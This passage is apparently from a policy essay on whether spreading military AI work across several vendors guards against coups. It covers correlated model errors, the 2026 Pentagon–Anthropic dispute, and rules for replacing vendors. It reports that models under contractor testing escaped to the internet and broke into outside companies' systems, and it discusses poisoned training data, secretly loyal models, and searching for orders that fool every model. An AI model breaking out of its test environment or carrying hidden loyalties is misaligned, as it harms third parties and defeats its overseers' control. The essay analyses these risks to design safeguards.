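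The choice of models may matter more. Kohli also tested his nine models on the benchmark used in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and found a correlation of 0.44, about twice the 0.21 among that paper's ten models. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Still, a buyer has good reason to measure the correlation among the vendors it is considering, since halving the correlation can help more than doubling the number of vendors.

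The highest figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, three vendors would count as only 1.2 independent votes. But the figure probably overstates the true overlap, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. When an event happens, every forecast short of certainty is too low, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

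### How rival vendors come to share a fault

It is unclear why models from competing companies make the same mistakes. Spiro suggests that they learn from much of the same internet text, pick up similar habits from human feedback, and have similar designs, but he did not test these explanations. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a different design may not be enough to make models differ. A saboteur could also exploit shared data by planting misleading text in one public source and waiting for several vendors to train on it.

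A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which may be cheaper than paying people to write examples. The new model may then copy the rival model's mistakes and perhaps a hidden disposition. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The figure doesn't prove that one model descended from the other, but a military buyer that saw it should ask both companies where their models came from.

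Ownership can link vendors even if their models have nothing in common. Google sells its own frontier models and is an investor in Anthropic. A stake in a rival reduces the reward for exposing its faults. In the earlier example with three vendors, a vendor kept quiet about a rival's fault if *δ* was at least 0.50, where *δ* is the value it put on the next period's profit. A vendor that owns 20% of the rival also bears a fifth of the rival's loss, so its gain from reporting falls from 50% of the rival's lost orders to 30%. Its stake also recovers a little of what it loses when the rival retaliates, so it keeps quiet at any *δ* of 0.33 or more.

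In 2026 the security firm Irregular was testing models for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. A mistake in the shared contractor's test set-up gave the models access to the internet, and models from all four developers got into the systems of outside organisations.

Google's case began in May with an exercise about a fictional company that happened to share a real company's name. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the model guessed a password to enter the real company's service. In other runs, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems. Meta said its own model had not escaped a secure testing space or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms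 Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular said the same problem had affected the other developers and that it had fixed all known issues.

This was a common-cause failure, although the models did not all react the same way. ETV Bharat reports that Gemini stopped after entering the real systems, while Anthropic's Claude continued after identifying the companies as real. So different training may still give some protection after a shared supplier makes a mistake. Nothing in these reports suggests that Irregular tampered with a model. But a hostile contractor in its position could have passed four faulty models or studied all four for weaknesses. A state could require its vendors to use different testers, but it might struggle to find enough good ones.

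Shared hardware also links vendors. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) warns that one flaw in Nvidia's chips could disable several vendors' systems. A cloud provider that hosts several vendors could do the same.

The buyer can also cause shared failures. Knight and Leveson thought their specification was clear, but Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguity in it. If a defence ministry gives every vendor the same definition of an unlawful order, any gap in that definition may appear in all the models. Two groups of lawyers could each write a definition and compare the two before any vendor sees them. The groups would have to work independently, because one person who writes both versions can repeat the same oversight.

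### What nobody has measured

Errors on test questions are honest mistakes, so shared errors don't show whether two models share a secret loyalty. Two models could misread the same clause of a constitution every time without having any loyalty in common. A contractor who tampered with two models could make both obey the same plotter, even if their mistakes on the test were entirely different. No study has measured how likely several vendors' systems are to back the same coup.

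A state therefore needs two estimates of *ρ*, one for mistakes and one for loyalties. The correlation between mistakes matters most in an executive coup, when a leader looks for an argument that persuades every vendor's models. If someone has subverted the vendors, the correlation between loyalties matters most. That correlation depends on who can get access to more than one company's models, so a buyer would learn more about it from staff records, ownership and suppliers than from test scores.

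Even for honest mistakes, the published averages may understate the risk. They come from questions that weren't designed to fool the models, whereas a plotting leader would look for an order that every vendor misjudges. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of his 1,000 items. If 5% of the leader's draft orders would fool every vendor, trying 45 unrelated drafts would give him a 90% chance of finding one that works. Treating each refusal as final would not stop him if he could first test his drafts privately on the vendors' civilian models, which may reason much like the military ones. The military models should therefore judge orders differently from the public versions, though this would raise their cost.

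The state could run its own trials by giving all the vendors' systems thousands of simulated orders, including illegal ones that lawyers and other AI models have worked hard to disguise, and calculating how often the systems fail together. This would give a useful estimate of joint failures caused by mistakes, but not of those caused by secret loyalties.

Testing also could not prove that failures are independent in software that must be extremely reliable, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two systems each fail once in a million cases and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in a trillion cases. At one test per second, a trillion tests would take more than 30,000 years.

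## When the buyer can replace a vendor that refuses

So far the list of vendors has been fixed, but a head of state who wants to use the army illegally may be able to change it. If one company's systems refuse his orders, he can give its contract to another. Each extra company in the market gives him another chance to find one whose systems comply.

### How extra vendors can help the leader

Suppose each vendor has an 80% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others, and the leader needs only one that accepts. He fails only if all *N* refuse. The chance of that is 0.8ᴺ, which falls from 80% with one vendor to 51% with three and 21% with seven. If several vendors must agree, adding vendors makes him more likely to fail.

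| Vendors | Leader fails if one acceptance is enough | Leader fails if he needs a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 7 | 21% | 97% |

The last column assumes that the leader can't choose who votes. Suppose three vendors vote, two must accept, and seven companies could fill the three places. If the leader can replace any vendor that refuses, he needs only two compliant companies among the seven, and his chance of success rises from 10% to 42%.

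Shared reasons to refuse protect the state, because the leader can't escape them by switching companies. This differs from a vote, where shared errors make the result less reliable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a common cause, such as a clear law, makes every vendor refuse, and that otherwise each refuses independently with a probability of two thirds. Each vendor still refuses 80% of the time overall, but the chance that all seven refuse is 44%, up from 21% if their decisions were fully independent.

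Fear could have the opposite effect. If the leader punishes the first vendor to refuse, and this lowers every other vendor's probability of refusing to 60%, the chance that all three refuse falls from 51% to 29%. With seven vendors, the chance that all refuse is 4%.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but in 2026 the US government replaced a vendor that had refused its terms. That case gives some evidence of how quickly a buyer can replace a vendor and what might prevent it from doing so.

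### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The four contracts did not give it four working alternatives. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Michael called this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, since a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals.

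The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

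On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. A leader may therefore be able to compel a vendor as well as replace it.

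Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons two days later in a *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and could not match the judgement of trained troops. On surveillance, he argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of anyone. He accepted that the department could choose its contractors and offered to help it move to another.

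Amodei had also given a reason that bears directly on coups. In an interview quoted in *Pentagon threatens retaliation* (2026), he worried that fully autonomous weapons would obey illegal orders that humans might refuse.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Zeale, *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Michael objected to letting one private company set the military's rules. Writing for a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. This objection is serious because an army that can't predict which lawful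 orders its software will refuse risks deadlock.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and in March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

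The Pentagon had some difficulty making the change. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. CNBC reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But although the Pentagon had depended on one model, it moved most of its classified work off it in a little over six months.

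The dispute concerned purely contractual limits on military use. It did not involve a coup or test whether a model would refuse an illegal order. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce the limits through the software and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. A leader who ignored such a contract would not have needed to replace the vendor until the vendor found out.

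### Seven suppliers and three frontier models

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to provide AI services on its classified networks. The Indian Express listed them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. An opinion piece by Roslyn Layton for Federal News Network adds Oracle and describes what each company was expected to contribute. SpaceX also supplies a model, Grok, because xAI is now its subsidiary, as International Business Times UK explains in *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

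| Supplier | Main contribution | Source of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT models | Yes |
| Google | Gemini models | Yes |
| SpaceX | Communications and Grok models | Yes |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Not an established one |
| Nvidia | Chips | No |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and deployment | No |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services and deployment | No |

By this count, seven suppliers provide three frontier models. The same three were available on the Pentagon's general AI platform at the end of August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Layton lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon for chips and cloud services, but they have also trained their own models, so a broader definition would give a higher number. If each of three sources has the illustrative 80% chance of refusing, a leader who needs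 one compliant model fails 51% of the time, compared with 21% for seven sources.

Reflection could become a fourth source. It makes open-weight models, whose trained parameters the government can hold and run itself. No company could withdraw such a model in a dispute, so it would be a useful backup. But the government could retrain it to remove any refusals, so it offers little protection against the government's leader.

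A vendor's ties to the leader may also affect whether it refuses him. The Indian Express notes that the president's son is a partner in an investment firm that backs Reflection. Albon reports that in 2025 Trump threatened to cancel government contracts held by Musk's companies. Neither fact shows that a company would obey an illegal order, but a state should not assume that a vendor whose owners or income depend on the leader is as likely as other vendors to refuse him.

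It is hard to tell how independent the remaining vendors' refusals would be. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI enforces those limits strictly, the Pentagon gained little freedom by switching. Amodei, whose company is a competitor, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the California court describes. Toh and Mullins write that the newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control.

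Employees at rival companies may share more of the refusing vendor's objections than their employers do. More than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on military use of Gemini, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), but Google signed an agreement anyway. Google had left Project Maven, a military programme that uses AI to help find targets, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins report that the data company Palantir quickly took over the contract, so the project continued under a new supplier.

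### Competing suppliers need not check one another

Michael praised the new arrangement because different models suit different missions. He told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. If users can pick a model for each task, they need only one model that will do it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Grok must approve ChatGPT's proposals, or that any supplier's systems would resist another's.

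Layton calls the ability to swap vendors a democratic safeguard, because it gives the Pentagon negotiating power and keeps any one company from becoming indispensable. That ability protects against a vendor that falls behind, overcharges or turns out to have subverted its models, but it also lets a leader drop a vendor for refusing.

A state can have both competition and mutual checks. It could let users pick freely among models for paperwork, logistics and analysis, and keep a fixed panel of vendors for the short list of orders that could help someone seize power. Moving other work to a more obedient company then wouldn't help the leader get those orders carried out.

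### What the courts protected

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the law behind one designation covered sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. Her order protected the company from punishment, but the Pentagon could still choose another vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

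Anthropic did not ask for more than that. In the other case, its lawyer said the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and the majority held that the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence included one occasion when Claude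 refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, according to the California order.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In late November, the Pentagon could therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under one law, while the California injunction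 blocked the wider measures.

A balance among vendors relies on models trained to refuse an illegal seizure of power, and the appeals ruling could affect that safeguard. According to Mondaq, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Training a model to refuse an illegal seizure of power also constrains what the military can do with it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A court might well treat the refusal of an illegal order differently, but a vendor couldn't be sure of that when it trained the model.

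Courts may also be too slow. Judge Lin blocked one designation within about a month, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. By the time it ruled in September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work. A leader planning to seize power could use a war, or provoke one, to get the same deference.

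Anthropic survived its refusal. It told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public that November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have kept refusing. A state comparing vendors should therefore count a large civilian business as an advantage.

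### Why the state needs spares

A balance designed for three vendors no longer works as intended when only two remain. The buyer may drop a vendor, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic; a vendor may withdraw, as Google did from Project Maven; or two vendors may merge.

The number of spare vendors the state needs depends on how long it takes to bring in a replacement. The Indian Express reports that the Pentagon used to need 18 months or longer to bring a new supplier onto its secret networks, and that newer entrants say it now takes less than three months. The table shows the chance that fewer than three vendors remain by the time a replacement could be ready, if each vendor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year.

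| Vendors at the start | If replacement takes 18 months | If replacement takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.02% |

Replacing vendors faster therefore helps slightly more in this example than holding one spare. But it leaves less time to look for a secret loyalty in the new vendor's models, and it lets a leader replace a vendor that refuses before a court can stop him. A fourth or fifth vendor already in service has neither drawback. It also means the state doesn't have to add a new force during a crisis, when rival guard units have sometimes provoked coups.

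A spare vendor has to be working before the state needs it. To be useful, it needs clearance, a connection to the network and regular practice at judging orders, and it should supply some of the weapons that could be used to resist a coup.

A replacement vendor also has to be independent of the vendors it might replace. International Business Times UK reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. After early 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If a state kept Anthropic as a spare for SpaceX's Grok, a dispute between the two companies could threaten both the main vendor and the spare.

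### Rules for removing a vendor

Spare vendors don't help if the leader can use removals to win votes. Suppose two of five vendors vote to accept a dangerous order and three refuse. If the law requires a majority of current vendors, the leader can drop two that refused and win by two votes to one. If the law always requires three acceptances, dropping vendors never helps him get an order approved.

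If an order always needs three vendors to accept it, each vendor that leaves makes lawful orders more likely to be blocked. At the 5% error rate used earlier, the share of lawful orders blocked rises from 0.12% with five vendors to 1.4% with four and 14% with three, when all of them must accept. The state can therefore lose one of the five without much trouble, but it should find a replacement before it loses another.

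With a fixed number, the leader's remaining option is to add compliant vendors. The law could require the legislature's consent to add a vendor and make the new vendor wait a year before it votes. Removing a vendor's robots from the capital should also count as a dangerous order, because those robots may be the ones that would resist him. He would then need agreement from the other vendors or a court to disarm a vendor he suspects is subverted.

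The legislature could also pass a law listing orders that every vendor's models must reject, such as arresting legislators or using force to stop an election. That would give all the vendors the same reason to refuse, so the leader would gain less by switching. It would also address Hegseth's complaint about a corporate veto, because elected representatives would set the limits and the companies would only implement them. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

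Informing the legislature would not be enough. One of the laws used against Anthropic requires the government to notify congressional committees. Hegseth did so, but the California court found that he didn't say in his letters which milder measures he had considered. Even a strong law would fail if the leader already controlled the legislature, so the state should pass it early and require more than a simple majority to repeal it.

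Contracts can add some protection. They could last longer than a leader's term and expire in different years, so no leader could replace the whole panel at once. They could also oblige the state to keep paying a vendor while a court reviews its removal. But a government willing to pay compensation can usually end a contract, so these terms would make replacement slower and more expensive without preventing it.

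Every such protection also makes it harder to remove a bad vendor. The state could reduce this problem by protecting a vendor only when it refuses an order on the legislature's list, and by letting the buyer move its other work elsewhere at any time. The leader could still claim to be dropping the vendor for poor performance, and courts may struggle to expose the pretext. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit, working from much the same record, attributed the government's action to the failed contract talks.

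With a simple time limit, no one would have to prove why the leader dropped a vendor. For example, a vendor that refused a listed order could keep its vote for the next year, whatever reason the leader gave for dropping it, unless a court found that its systems were subverted.
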